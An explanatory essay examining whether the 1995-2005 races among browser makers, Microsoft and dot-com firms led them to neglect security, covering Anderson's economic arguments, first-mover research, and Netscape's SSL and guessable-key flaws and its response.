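# Did Early Internet Platform Races Cause Underinvestment in Security, and What Changed It?

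## What is the claim, and which firms and years does it cover?

Between 1995 and 2005 the web grew from a tool for universities and enthusiasts into a mass market. Firms competed over browsers, operating systems, and the new business of selling goods and moving money online. Many of their products were easy to attack. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson complained that Microsoft's Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and that application developers could easily bypass the controls in Windows NT, the version for businesses.

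Anderson also offered the explanation at issue here, that the firms were in a platform race. They were competing to be first to sign up users and outside developers in a market that people expected to end with one or a few winners. A firm in that position gains much more from being early than from being safe. Cynics blamed Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, for the habit that Anderson summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", but Anderson thought it perfectly rational in many such markets. He based his case on economic reasoning and examples, and did not measure how much security work any firm had put off.

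Spelled out, the claim has three parts:

1. From about 1995, firms raced for users and developers.
2. Because they were racing, they put off security work (preventing, finding and repairing weaknesses that an attacker could use) and trust work (preventing fraud, abuse and misuse of customers' data on a service).
3. Something later made them reverse course.

Whether firms raced is the easiest of these to check. Evidence of a race would be internal documents in which managers predicted a single winner, followed by spending that made sense only if they believed it, such as giving the product away.

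It is much harder to show that the races caused the underinvestment, because flaws in a product don't show why they are there. Good evidence would include records of a firm that knew about specific security work and postponed it to meet a date or please developers. It would also include a comparison, either between firms under strong and weak competitive pressure or within one firm before and after its race ended. Without such evidence, other explanations fit the same facts. Buyers may have been unable to tell a secure product from an insecure one, the law may never have made sellers pay for insecure products, or firms may not have foreseen the threat. Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, wrote that the early internet had no attacks because only academics used it, and that criminals arrived after the boom. That account is slightly oversimplified, since a graduate student's runaway program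 disabled thousands of machines in 1988, but a product planner in 1995 could reasonably have thought the danger was small.

Showing that firms reversed their underinvestment in security requires a dated change in what they did, some sign that harm fell afterwards, and a reason to credit a particular event. Microsoft had largely won the browser contest by 1998 but made security a company-wide priority only in 2002. Either the end of that contest was not enough to change its priorities, or Microsoft thought it was still competing in others.

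### What counts as underinvestment

A firm underinvests in security when it spends less than would be best, counting the harm to everyone and not only to itself. A firm that ships flawed software is not necessarily underinvesting, because some flaws would cost more to prevent than all the harm they cause, and leaving those in is the right decision.

Let *x* be a firm's spending on security, *H*(*x*) the total harm caused by the remaining flaws, and *F*(*x*) the part of that harm the firm bears through lost sales, repairs and lawsuits. The best spending for everyone minimizes *x* + *H*(*x*), while a firm that considers only its own accounts minimizes *x* + *F*(*x*). If an extra dollar spent on security reduces the firm's own losses by less than it reduces total harm, the firm spends too little, and underinvestment is the difference between the two levels of spending.

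Suppose a flaw would cost a firm $1 million to prevent and $300,000 if left in. If the total harm to everyone is $600,000, the firm should leave it in. If the total is $5 million, leaving it in is underinvestment. The firm makes the same choice in both cases because its own costs are the same.

Harm that falls on people outside a transaction is an externality. Anderson took his example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000 attackers used large numbers of hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic until they stopped working. Varian observed that a PC owner might happily pay $100 for software to protect her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop that machine being used against Amazon. According to the survey article *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared the problem to air pollution, also in 2000, because the owner of an insecure PC, like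 someone burning coal at home, does not bear the full cost.

Both the cost of preventing security failures and the harm they cause are hard to estimate. The cost of prevention includes delay as well as engineers' wages. If a security review holds a browser back for six months, its users lose six months of browsing. The harm can be far larger than what criminals take. In 2010 Rustock, a network of hijacked PCs, sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion, so Anderson put the damage at roughly a hundred dollars for every dollar the gang made.

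Security budgets alone don't show whether firms underinvested. In disputes over cash machines, the burden of proof was on the bank in the United States and on the customer in Britain. American banks spent less on security than British banks and had much less fraud.

Some people doubt that there was much underinvestment. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Communications of the ACM that organisations had known the standard protective measures for decades and mostly skipped them because "cybersecurity has simply not been very important" to them. He made an exception for companies that lost large databases of personal information, which he said had misjudged the risk. Part of his evidence is that online crime has stayed limited, which is relevant to total harm. He also treats organisations' choices as a sign that security is not urgent, but this is weaker evidence because those choices reflect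 the organisations' own losses from insecurity (*F*), while the dispute is about *H*.

### The vocabulary of the race

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The standard example from the period is Windows, and the fullest account is the *Findings of Fact* that the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued in November 1999 in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft. Developers wrote first for the system with the most users, and users chose the system with the most programs. Windows had more than 70,000 applications. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp. That system reached about 2,500 applications and a tenth of the market, and IBM stopped trying in 1996.

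A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival product. A Windows owner who preferred Apple's system had to buy a new computer and accessories, replace programs, convert old files and learn the new system. The court concluded that very few people would switch even if the price of Windows rose substantially, because the operating system was a small part of a PC's cost.

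First-mover advantage is a lasting gain from entering a market before rivals. Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, claimed it by name in *Newsweek* in November 1999, when he dismissed Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart and called himself "the grizzled veteran at this thing". eToys went bankrupt in 2001. Whether such advantages were real hardly matters for the claim about security, because a manager who wrongly believes in them will hurry just as much.

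The Blaster worm of 2003 illustrates three security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and Windows had one in the component that handled requests from other computers. A patch is a correction issued after the software's release, and Microsoft published one for this flaw in July. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. In August, Blaster infected machines whose owners had not installed the patch, without anyone opening an attachment, and many of those machines kept restarting. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. *Economics of Information Security*, an introduction to a set of journal articles, describes a debate over disclosure in which this point came up.

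### From Netscape's share sale to the first breach law

Netscape, founded in April 1994, was racing to make its browser, Navigator, the standard way onto the web. Netscape (1994) announced version 1.0 on 15 December 1994. Navigator was free for academic and non-profit use and for evaluation, and cost commercial users $39. The firm expected to earn money from the software that ran websites, and priced a version with built-in encryption at $5,000, against $1,495 for one without. Where security work opened a market, as encryption did for online payment, Netscape did it first and advertised it, so the early racers did not ignore security entirely.

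By the summer of 1995, Netscape's Navigator had more than 70 percent of the browser market, but the company had yet to make a profit, according to The 1995 Blog's *The Netscape moment 21 years on* (2016). On 9 August it sold 5 million shares to the public at $28 each. The shares closed that day at $58.25, valuing the company at nearly $3 billion, according to Quartz's *Netscape changed the internet—and the world—when it went public*.

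On 26 May 1995 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", which gave the internet "the highest level of importance" and said of Netscape that "we have to match and beat their offerings". Both lines are quoted in The 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020). Netscape's browser, Navigator, also threatened Microsoft's operating system business. It ran on more than fifteen operating systems, and a program written for Navigator would run on all of them. If developers moved there, it would matter much less which operating system a customer had. Microsoft released Internet Explorer in July 1995. It spent over $100 million a year on development and gave the browser away, according to ITPro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*.

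Netscape needed technical information from Microsoft to finish its browser for Windows 95, but Microsoft withheld it until late October 1995, so Netscape missed most of the Christmas season. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that over the next three years, Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70 percent to around 50 percent, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5 percent to around 50 percent. The court attributed much of this to Microsoft's deals with PC makers, internet providers and Apple, and only part of it to a better browser. Speed was an advantage in this race, but owning Windows was a greater one, and Netscape lost despite moving first.

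The slogan among online shops was "Get Big Fast". Amazon, eToys and the pet-supplies seller Pets.com raced for customers, while the auction site eBay raced to gather buyers and sellers in one place. PayPal and its competitors raced for account holders, because a payment service is useful only if the other party has it too. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*, collected comments from investors and the press at the time. After Christmas 1998, reporters judged the shops by revenue and customer numbers and seldom mentioned profit. A venture capitalist said in November 1999 that a market leader was great, a runner-up pretty good, and "number three is why bother".

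Goldfarb and colleagues also had data on internet start-ups that sent business plans to one particular venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. Close to half survived five years, a rate no worse than in other young industries, and those that raised more money were no more likely to survive. They concluded that the economic theory behind the slogan was sound but that investors had applied it to markets where it did not hold. This weakens the argument that firms had to neglect security to survive, since many firms outside a few markets, such as operating systems, may have gained nothing by hurrying.

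The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell from a peak of 5,132 on 10 March 2000 to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, and funding for the platform races largely dried up. Around the same time, the Code Red and Nimda worms spread in 2001, followed by Slammer and Blaster in 2003. In July 2003 the first breach-notification law took effect in California, requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data has been exposed. By 2005 other American states had begun to copy it, and Microsoft had made a fixed sequence of security steps compulsory for its own developers, so 2005 is a reasonable end point for the period covered here.

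People are asking the question again because the companies building the most capable AI models are also competing for users and outside developers, and critics fear they will put off testing and safeguards, as companies put off security in the early web race. That race is one of the few such races old enough for its outcome to be known. The trade press drew the parallel as early as 2023, when Neowin's *Bill Gates' "Internet Tidal Wave" memo 28 years ago today* likened the 1995 memo to Microsoft's push into AI.

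## Why would a race for users make firms put off security?

Anderson's explanation begins with three features of the software business. One is the network effect. Another is that a program may cost millions to develop but almost nothing to copy, so if rivals compete on price alone, the price falls towards zero and nobody recovers the development cost. The third is switching costs, which help a firm keep its customers even when a rival sells something similar for less. Anderson cited a result from economic theory that the value of a firm's customer base should equal the total cost to those customers of leaving. If a million customers would each lose $200 by switching, the customer base is worth about $200 million, and a firm can justify spending nearly that much to sign them up before its rivals do.

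Markets like this tend to end with one dominant firm, and the expectation that a firm will win can be enough to start the process. When developers expected the PC to outsell Apple's Macintosh, they wrote programs for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. That gave customers a reason to buy PCs, which proved the developers right. So a firm wants people to believe early that it will win, which is hard to achieve without a product on sale.

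In such a market, a firm that spends six months hunting for security flaws gives a rival six months to sign up users who may never come back. The flaws do the firm little harm in the meantime, and it can repair them once it has the users, which is the reasoning behind leaving security until "version 3". Anderson noted that consultants often blamed a failed design on a client who wanted only as much security as would fit on the product in one week for $10,000. He thought such requests reflected more than stupid management, because clients in a hurry were often responding sensibly to their market.

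Even without deadlines, a platform owner has a reason to leave out strict security, because it makes developers' work harder. Windows was valuable because other firms wrote programs for it, and Anderson thought that successful platforms courted those firms even harder than they courted users. Windows NT had access controls, which are rules about which people and programs may read or change which files. These often made no difference, because most applications either ran with an administrator's full powers or needed risky system services switched on. Anderson argued that enforcing the rules would have made Windows less valuable, because programs for it would have been harder to write. Users bore the cost instead. He cited Odlyzko's estimate that the support costs Microsoft left to its users, together with the time they lost waiting for PCs to start and shut down, greatly exceeded the company's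 revenue.

A later release or victory in the race would not obviously fix this second kind of neglect, because once thousands of programs rely on having full control of the machine, tighter rules break them. Engineers had understood since the early 1970s that they could put everything security depends on into a core small enough to check thoroughly. Anderson did not expect to see such a core soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and the platform less attractive as a result.

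Anderson did expect firms to build security features that helped them keep customers. His example was Microsoft Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password and already had 40 million users. Microsoft stored all the users' credit card details, creating a huge target for thieves. Passport also used a proprietary variant of a standard protocol, which at first tied participating websites to Microsoft's server software. He saw Passport as an attempt to control the markets for web servers and for data on what people bought.

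### Three causes that need no race

The same paper contains other explanations, and each of them would produce insecure software even if no firm were in a hurry.

The first is harm that falls on others, as when hijacked PCs flooded well-known websites in 2000. Anderson compared it to the tragedy of the commons. When one of a hundred peasants adds a sheep to the village common, he gets nearly all the benefit and the other ninety-nine each lose a little grass, so everyone adds sheep until the grass is gone. Software makers sell to PC owners, who have little reason to pay for protecting strangers, so the makers have little reason to build that protection. Varian suggested charging the operators of the networks that the attacks came from, since they could press their customers to install defences.

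Firms also put off security because buyers cannot judge it. Anderson explained this with the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Similarly, a software firm that spends heavily on removing flaws cannot easily prove that its product is more secure, so it cannot charge more for it, and a rival that skipped the work can undercut it.

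Anderson was scathing about independent testing, which should have solved this problem. Under the Orange Book, the American government's older scheme, the government tested products that it was going to rely on itself. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid the tester, and so had a reason to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. Still, the used-car argument applies only to what buyers cannot see. Netscape could charge over three times as much for a web server with encryption because customers could check whether the server had it, though nobody could check how many flaws it had.

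The third cause is liability. Anderson's evidence was strongest here because he could compare firms in the same business under different rules. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers who disputed a cash withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in all three countries grew careless until they suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks did better because they paid for their own failures and spent accordingly. Four countries are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways, but a race for users would be hard pressed to explain the pattern.

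### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a mathematical model of a software firm that decides when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The two decisions reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in patching can release its product earlier.

*Sell First, Fix Later* assumes that a patch costs about the same however many people receive it. A patch that costs $2 million to write would cost $20 per customer for 100,000 customers, but four cents per customer for 50 million. A carmaker that has to replace a $200 part pays $200 per car at either scale. A software firm that expects a large market therefore has an incentive to release early, with more bugs, and patch later. According to the paper's 2006 version, market size has no such effect on quality in markets for physical goods. Cheap copying can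 thus produce the "version 3" logic of releasing early and fixing later, even without a network effect.

Another of their results is that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for everyone. One reason is that it charges high prices and sells to fewer people, so it spreads the cost of patching over a smaller market. It also collects only part of what users gain from having the product sooner. Shipping with known bugs is therefore weak evidence of underinvestment, and in some markets users would have been better off with a buggier product earlier.

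In the 2003 paper's model with a competitor, the firm that offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it makes up for them by arriving sooner and spending more on patches. Competition therefore pushes firms in the direction Anderson predicted, but because a monopolist releases too late, the push can either improve matters or go too far, depending on the size of the harm. The abstract of the 2006 version includes the monopoly results but omits this one. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) attempted to measure how competition affects patching in practice.

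The model concerns bugs in general, but security flaws are worse in two ways. A crash annoys the program's owner, who can refuse to buy the next version, while a worm harms strangers. And an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. Anderson gave an arithmetic argument for why patching leaves so many. Suppose a product like Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1 percent. (Anderson mistakenly wrote 100,000 and 10 percent, which understates his point.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, but together they still do far less testing than the defender. The argument is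 weaker if many flaws share a cause. Anderson acknowledged that if half the dangerous bugs were the same kind of memory error, a new compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, might remove that half.

These causes can be combined in an example with invented costs, in millions of dollars. A firm can delay its product to remove a set of flaws, which will cost it 30, or ship now and write a patch for 5. Some users will install the patch late or never, so the flaws will still cause harm of 40. If the firm bears a share *s* of that harm, shipping now costs it 40*s* + 5, which is less than 30 whenever *s* is below 62.5 percent. A firm that bears half the harm will therefore ship, because doing so costs it only 25. The total cost, including the harm that others bear, is 45, compared with 30 for the delay.

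Suppose that 20 of the 30 is business a rival would take during the delay, and the other 10 is the ordinary cost of selling later. Without a rival, waiting costs 10, and the firm ships early only if its share of the harm is below 12.5 percent.

| Firm's share of the harm | Firm's cost of shipping now | In a race (waiting costs 30) | No race (waiting costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 7 | Ships | Ships |
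| 40 percent | 21 | Ships | Waits |
| 80 percent | 37 | Waits | Waits |

The race changes the decision only in the middle row. A firm that bears almost none of the harm will neglect security with or without rivals, and liability and uninformed buyers are enough to explain why. Blaming the race for a particular firm's neglect requires showing that the firm bore enough of the harm to care about it but not enough to wait.

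Competition also pushes two firms in the middle row to ship. If both ship, each pays 21. If both wait, each pays 10 and neither takes business from the other. But if only one ships, it pays 21 and takes 20 of its rival's business, for a net cost of 1, while the rival pays 10 and loses 20, for a total of 30. So each firm does better by shipping, whatever it expects the other to do. Both would gain from a rule that made them wait. Firms in the top row would lose from such a rule and would probably oppose it.

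### Did it pay to be first?

In a race for users, a firm that waits loses a lot only if the customers it misses then stay with its rival, and it has to predict whether they will. Management researchers have disagreed for decades about how often customers stay. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, argued that an early lead lasts only if the market has at least some of four features: technology the firm can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take before others, switching costs, and network effects. They wrote that in the dot-com years, companies and venture capitalists raced to be first without thinking carefully about which of these would protect them.

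Followers also have advantages, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes and enter a market whose buyers already understand the product. Lieberman and Montgomery cited early studies by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost and had copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. A firm that expects to learn from a pioneer may wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) describes a model in which competition can lead to either premature release or too little entry.

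Much of the early evidence that pioneers do better was flawed because researchers had often counted the early market leader as the pioneer when the real pioneer had failed and vanished from the records. Bolton (2007) reviewed the studies that corrected this in *Believing in First Mover Advantage*. Golder and Tellis (1993) used historical sources and found that about half of true pioneers had failed, and that early market leaders had typically entered almost 13 years after the pioneer. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers were on average less profitable than later entrants in the long run, although patents and other favourable conditions could reverse this.

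A lasting lead seemed especially hard to build in online retail. Finkelstein (2002), in *First-Mover Advantage for Internet Startups*, pointed out that almost anyone could set up a website and that customers could easily switch sellers by using comparison sites to find the lowest price. About 200 American companies started selling cosmetics online within four years, yet established firms such as Estée Lauder and L'Oréal continued to dominate the market. Autobytel, the first firm to sell cars online, spent more than its entire revenue on marketing, with little effect on its market share. Finkelstein also thought that people had misidentified the first movers, since a toy chain with decades of experience in buying and delivering toys was ahead of eToys in most of the ways that mattered.

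Lieberman tested the idea directly on internet firms in a 2007 paper, *Did first-mover advantage survive the dotcom crash?* According to the bank Julius Baer's *First movers*, which gives the fullest account of its conclusion, he looked at a wide range of internet markets and found that being first brought only a minimal advantage unless other conditions were present. Early entrants that owned patents were more likely to survive, and he credited eBay's success to network effects, since sellers go where the bidders are. Google, by contrast, was a follower. These findings deserve some caution because Lieberman gave up on the project. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, he could not settle which firms belonged in the sample, such as whether a firm that entered two days after another was also a first mover, or over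 how many years to measure the advantage.

Anderson's argument depends on network effects, and even where they exist the evidence is mixed. Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy (2004), in *First In, First Out?*, studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects shortened pioneers' survival, with exceptions for more radical and more technologically intense products. One reason may be that buyers wait to see which product others choose. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that pioneers of digital platforms also have to guess what people will want from a new kind of product, and have difficulty changing course if they guess wrong.

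A market can end with one dominant firm that wasn't the first to enter. *First mover advantage* (Lieberman, 2010) calls Microsoft a commonly cited example of a "fast follower", and Microsoft came from behind in browsers. This weakens the popular version of the argument more than Anderson's, because followers hurry too, as Gates's 1995 memo shows. The important question for security is whether a firm expects to lose users permanently if it delays, and a firm trying to catch up with Netscape could expect that as easily as Netscape could.

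Eisenmann (2006), in *Internet companies' growth strategies*, studied how much internet companies spent on winning customers early and how they fared later. First movers spent significantly more on early marketing than others did. Companies in markets with network effects or other increasing returns did not spend significantly more, although in theory they had the most to gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms hurried to grow because their markets rewarded it.

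Eisenmann also found that the typical company earned no positive long-term return, even though its marketing spending was close to optimal. Most would have done even worse with smaller marketing budgets. A firm that has already entered a crowded market may be right to spend heavily, even if it would have done better never to enter. The finding suggests that the racers were not simply foolish, but it concerns only marketing. Money for a security review would have come from a different part of the budget, and Eisenmann's results do not show whether firms could have spared it.

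### A race that people only believed in

If network effects do not explain who hurried, imitation might. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller argued that "Get Big Fast" was a belief cascade, in which people stop relying on their own information and copy one another. In their model, venture capitalists judge start-ups one after another. Each has a private, unreliable hint about whether a business needs to be large or would do better small, and can see the others' investments but not their hints. If the first few all make large investments, the next investor assumes they had good reasons and does the same, even if her own hint points the other way. After that, investments reveal no new information because everyone is copying. The cascade can last only until the results of the early investments are known.

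Goldfarb and colleagues thought that academic theory had contributed to the cascade. They named *Information Rules*, by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, among the works that popularized ideas about lock-in for business readers. Anderson recommended the same book as a good introduction to network economics. His explanation for why firms rushed therefore uses the same theory that may have helped persuade them to rush, and it would look convincing in hindsight even in markets where the theory did not hold.

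Goldfarb and colleagues used the money each of 788 start-ups had raised as a rough measure of whether it was trying to get big fast, and found that the better-funded ones survived no longer than the rest. They also estimated investors' returns on the 138 firms that had raised at least $3 million each. Of these, 69 had closed, 17 had paid investors through a sale or similar event, and 52 were still running as private companies. Investors had lost 44.5 percent a year on the firms whose fate was known. Even if every private company had later paid out as well as the average of the 17, the annual return would have been about 11 percent, far below the usual estimates for venture capital.

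This evidence is suggestive, and the researchers acknowledged its limits. They had no independent measure of how good each start-up was. Venture capitalists presumably picked the better ones, which should have made funded firms last longer, so the fact that they did not strengthens the evidence. But a venture capitalist may close a firm that its founder would have kept going as a modest business.

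Bolton's evidence on how the idea spread fits the account. She searched articles published between 1985 and 2002 for the term "first mover". Of the articles that used it, 61 percent in the business press and 67 percent in large newspapers also mentioned an advantage, compared with 25 and 31 percent in two databases of scholarly articles. Use of the term in newspapers grew by about 23 percent a year. She also surveyed 4,819 managers, whose average agreement that first movers have a significant advantage was only mildly favourable, at 4.71 on a scale of one to seven. Managers who read more business magazines agreed more strongly, but it is unclear from the survey whether the magazines persuaded them or believers read more magazines.

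A false belief in a race can cause neglect because a firm acts on what it expects waiting to cost. Suppose the firm that bears 40 percent of the harm would really lose 10 by waiting, because its customers can come and go as they please, but its managers expect it to lose 30. They ship, so the firm pays 21 to avoid losing 10, and everyone together pays 45. In a real race, shipping early would at least have protected the firm's own business, but here even the firm is worse off.

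Managers who doubted the idea may have had little choice but to follow it, since their investors believed it. Shops judged on customers and revenue had nothing to gain in the next funding round from a slow, careful launch. Goldfarb and colleagues report that before Christmas 1999 the press discussed what online shops needed to grow: doubled or trebled server capacity, massive advertising, quicker replies to e-mail, and orders that arrived on time. The researchers do not list security, but they were not looking for it.

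The belief that the first firm wins also seemed to confirm itself for a while. Entrepreneurs who thought the first firm had already won stayed out, so that firm faced less competition and its survival looked like proof. That ended after Christmas 1999, when online sales doubled or tripled but few of the firms made a profit. By the end of 2000, no internet companies backed by venture capital were going public. Bolton found that the phrase "first mover" kept spreading after the crash, so the crash seems to have cut off funding more than it weakened the belief.

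If online shops hurried because they were imitating others, the pressure on them should have eased after 2000, along with any neglect of security it had caused. Microsoft's position was different because the network effects around Windows were real, and the fall in internet share prices did not weaken them.

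## What did Netscape and Microsoft ship, and what did they put off?

Netscape worked on security early because online shops needed it. Web pages and forms crossed the internet as readable text, so anyone with access to a machine along the route could copy a customer's card number. According to *The Legend of Kipp Hickman* (Ristić, 2025), Netscape engineer Kipp Hickman took on the problem in late 1994 and designed and wrote a solution in three months. This was the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a set of rules that lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key and encrypt what they send each other. Later versions, called TLS, still protect most web traffic.

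Somebody broke version 1 of Netscape's SSL protocol within ten minutes of its unveiling, according to *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems* (Gutmann, 1996). Netscape published the SSL specification in November 1994, and one of the company's founders asked web developers for comments in *info on proposed SSL protocol and Netscape implementation* (Andreessen, 1994).

SSL version 2, which shipped to customers, still had serious weaknesses. Hickman later said the team had designed SSL mostly against people who only listen in. The team also learned of attackers who sit between the browser and the website and alter the traffic, but Hickman said of the protection against them, "we just threw that in at the end". The browser opened each connection by sending an unprotected list of the encryption methods it could use. An attacker could delete the strong ones, and the two sides would settle on a weak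 one without noticing. In 1996 Wagner and Schneier, in *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol*, found that version 3 had fixed this by making each side check the whole opening exchange once they shared a secret.

### The guessable keys

The best-known flaw was in Netscape's code, not in the rules it had published. Encryption protects a message only if nobody can guess the key, so a browser has to choose its keys at random. A computer can't produce random numbers by following instructions, so it starts from an unpredictable number, called a seed, and repeatedly scrambles it into a stream that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed and the method can reproduce the stream. On Unix computers, Netscape made its seed from the time of day and two process numbers, which the operating system assigns to running programs, usually in sequence.

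Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two PhD students at Berkeley, discovered this in September 1995 by working backwards from the finished program, because Netscape would not release the details. *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* describes an attacker with an account on the same Unix machine as the victim. The attacker could get both process numbers from a standard command and the time, to the nearest second, from the network traffic. Only the microseconds were unknown, which left a million possible seeds. The browser also sent a number from the same random stream unencrypted at the start of each connection, so the attacker could try seeds until one produced that number. Trying all million took about 25 seconds.

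The 25 seconds assumed an account on the victim's machine. Without one, an attacker would have needed more than a century at that speed to try every possible combination of process numbers and microseconds. But the process numbers were easy to narrow down. One was often simply 1. To estimate the other, an attacker could send an email to a nonexistent address on the machine, because the returned message often contained a recent process number. If that left ten candidates, the search would take about four minutes. The American version of the browser had 128-bit keys, which nobody could have found by trying them all. (The international version used much shorter keys because of US export limits.)

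Wagner (1995), in *Re: SSL implementation problem at Netscape*, called the Netscape flaw a "silly bug". Avoiding it required no new research. Gutmann pointed out that in November 1994 a programmers' magazine had printed ready-to-use code for generating random numbers, and that internet engineers had published guidance the next month. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security, which supplied Netscape's encryption software, said he had offered to review the browser's security before its first release and that Netscape had declined.

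This is the best evidence that Netscape passed up specific security work, but it comes from a supplier, and Goldberg and Wagner, who reported it, gave no reason for the refusal. A wish to keep the code private would explain it just as well as a deadline. Hallam-Baker (1996), replying to Gutmann, made the more serious accusation that Hickman had disconnected the part of RSA's software meant to detect poor random numbers. If so, somebody at Netscape knowingly removed a safeguard, but the claim rests on one mailing-list message written a year later. The check might not have caught this flaw anyway, because numbers scrambled from a guessable seed still look random.

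### Netscape's response

Netscape moved fast once the flaw was public. Goldberg posted the finding on 18 September, and a week later Weinstein (1995), in *Security Update news release*, relayed the company's announcement that test versions of the repaired software would be available on 27 September. The new version used many times more random information. Netscape had posted the repair's source code publicly and hired outside experts to review it.

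The same update addressed possible buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more text than it has set aside room for. An attacker could write a web address so long that it spilled into other parts of the browser's memory and made the browser run the attacker's instructions. The Morris worm had used the same kind of error in 1988, so Netscape's engineers had a well-known example of the danger.

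Parekh (1995), in *COMMUNITY CONNEXION CORRECTS INACCURACIES IN NETSCAPE PRESS RELEASE*, praised Netscape for responding within two days but complained that it had overstated the time an attack would take by a factor of about a hundred. He added that many security specialists considered the planned repair only partial. An anonymous tester soon found a new fault in the repaired server software. On Windows, it gradually ran out of file handles, and some steps for collecting random data then failed without warning. Goldberg and Wagner objected that Netscape had published the source code for the repair but not for its other security software.

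In October Netscape announced the Bugs Bounty. According to Newsbytes' *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995), the first person to report a severe security bug would get $1,000, and people who found lesser ones would get merchandise. It covered only the test versions of Navigator 2.0, not the version customers were already using. A spokesperson thought it was the first contest of its kind, although Parekh's company, a small internet provider, was already giving T-shirts to people who found holes in Netscape's software.

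An anonymous critic, in *Re: Netscape rewards are an insult* (1995), called Netscape's bounty a sham, thrown together from leftover shirts and cups to repair the damage from the Berkeley finding. Netscape's Jeff Weinstein had described it as an experiment of unknown value. Wagner had taken it as a sign that Netscape was beginning to accept the need for outside review, but he also wanted the company to employ real experts. Weinstein replied that the company was paying consultants to review everything related to security.

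The critic had a point about publicity. Netscape's announcements of the repair and the bounty quoted its vice president of marketing, and $1,000 was a tiny sum for a company worth billions. Hiring consultants was a more substantial change, since Netscape was now paying for the kind of review it had earlier turned down when it was offered for free. It made that change within weeks of a front-page story in the *New York Times*, while still racing Microsoft.

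### Building software on "Internet time"

Netscape depended on its users to find bugs even without a bounty. In mid-1998 its browser division had about 110 software engineers and 50 testers, and it had to test the browser on about twenty operating system versions. Testing on a single operating system took two to three days. Microsoft usually gave each developer a tester, and the pair tried out new code before adding it to the shared product. Netscape did not have the staff for that. It released public test versions about every six weeks during development and allowed two or three weeks for final checks.

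Michael Toy, who managed most of Netscape's browser releases, said it was impossible to ship one without adding features late, because something that had seemed six to nine months away would suddenly become urgent. Netscape added Netcaster, a tool that delivered web content to users automatically, three-quarters of the way through work on Communicator 4.0, the 1997 successor to Navigator. Netcaster was in none of the written plans. Debby Meredith, who ran browser development, said Netscape wanted to beat Microsoft, which was working on something similar. Late additions like this got much less testing than the rest of the product. Netcaster worked poorly at first, and neither company's version caught on.

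Netscape had no set policy on when programmers should review each other's code, and Microsoft was only slightly stricter, though its early Internet Explorer teams reviewed every change. Ben Slivka, who managed the first three versions, said he had no budget limit, so a lack of money can't explain the browser's weaknesses. Code reviews would not have prevented the worst of them, because reviewers check whether code does what its designer intended, and much of the trouble came from features that worked as intended.

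Researchers interviewed staff at a wider range of companies about how they built internet software. Baskerville, Levine and colleagues (2001), in *How Internet software companies negotiate quality*, concluded that innovation and the pressure to reach the market quickly worked against software quality. Pries-Heje, Baskerville and colleagues (2004) gave more detail on the interviews in *The High Speed Balancing Game*. In late 2000 they visited nine American organisations, from a 20-person start-up to companies with more than 100,000 employees. One firm finished a development cycle in 2 to 15 days. An employee at a corporate travel company told them that "compressed cycles mean that quality suffers". Customers wanted new functions immediately and put up with some unreliability, so developers planned to rebuild the bad parts later.

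The researchers returned in 2002, after the crash. Nearly every firm was under as much pressure to be fast as before, but quality now mattered much more. Someone at the same travel company said of customers, "They'll forget you're late but they won't forget if it's bad". Investors had become scarce, managers had to justify each project by the money it would earn, and customers had become more demanding. This suggests that how carefully the firms worked had depended on what customers would forgive as well as on the pressure to be fast.

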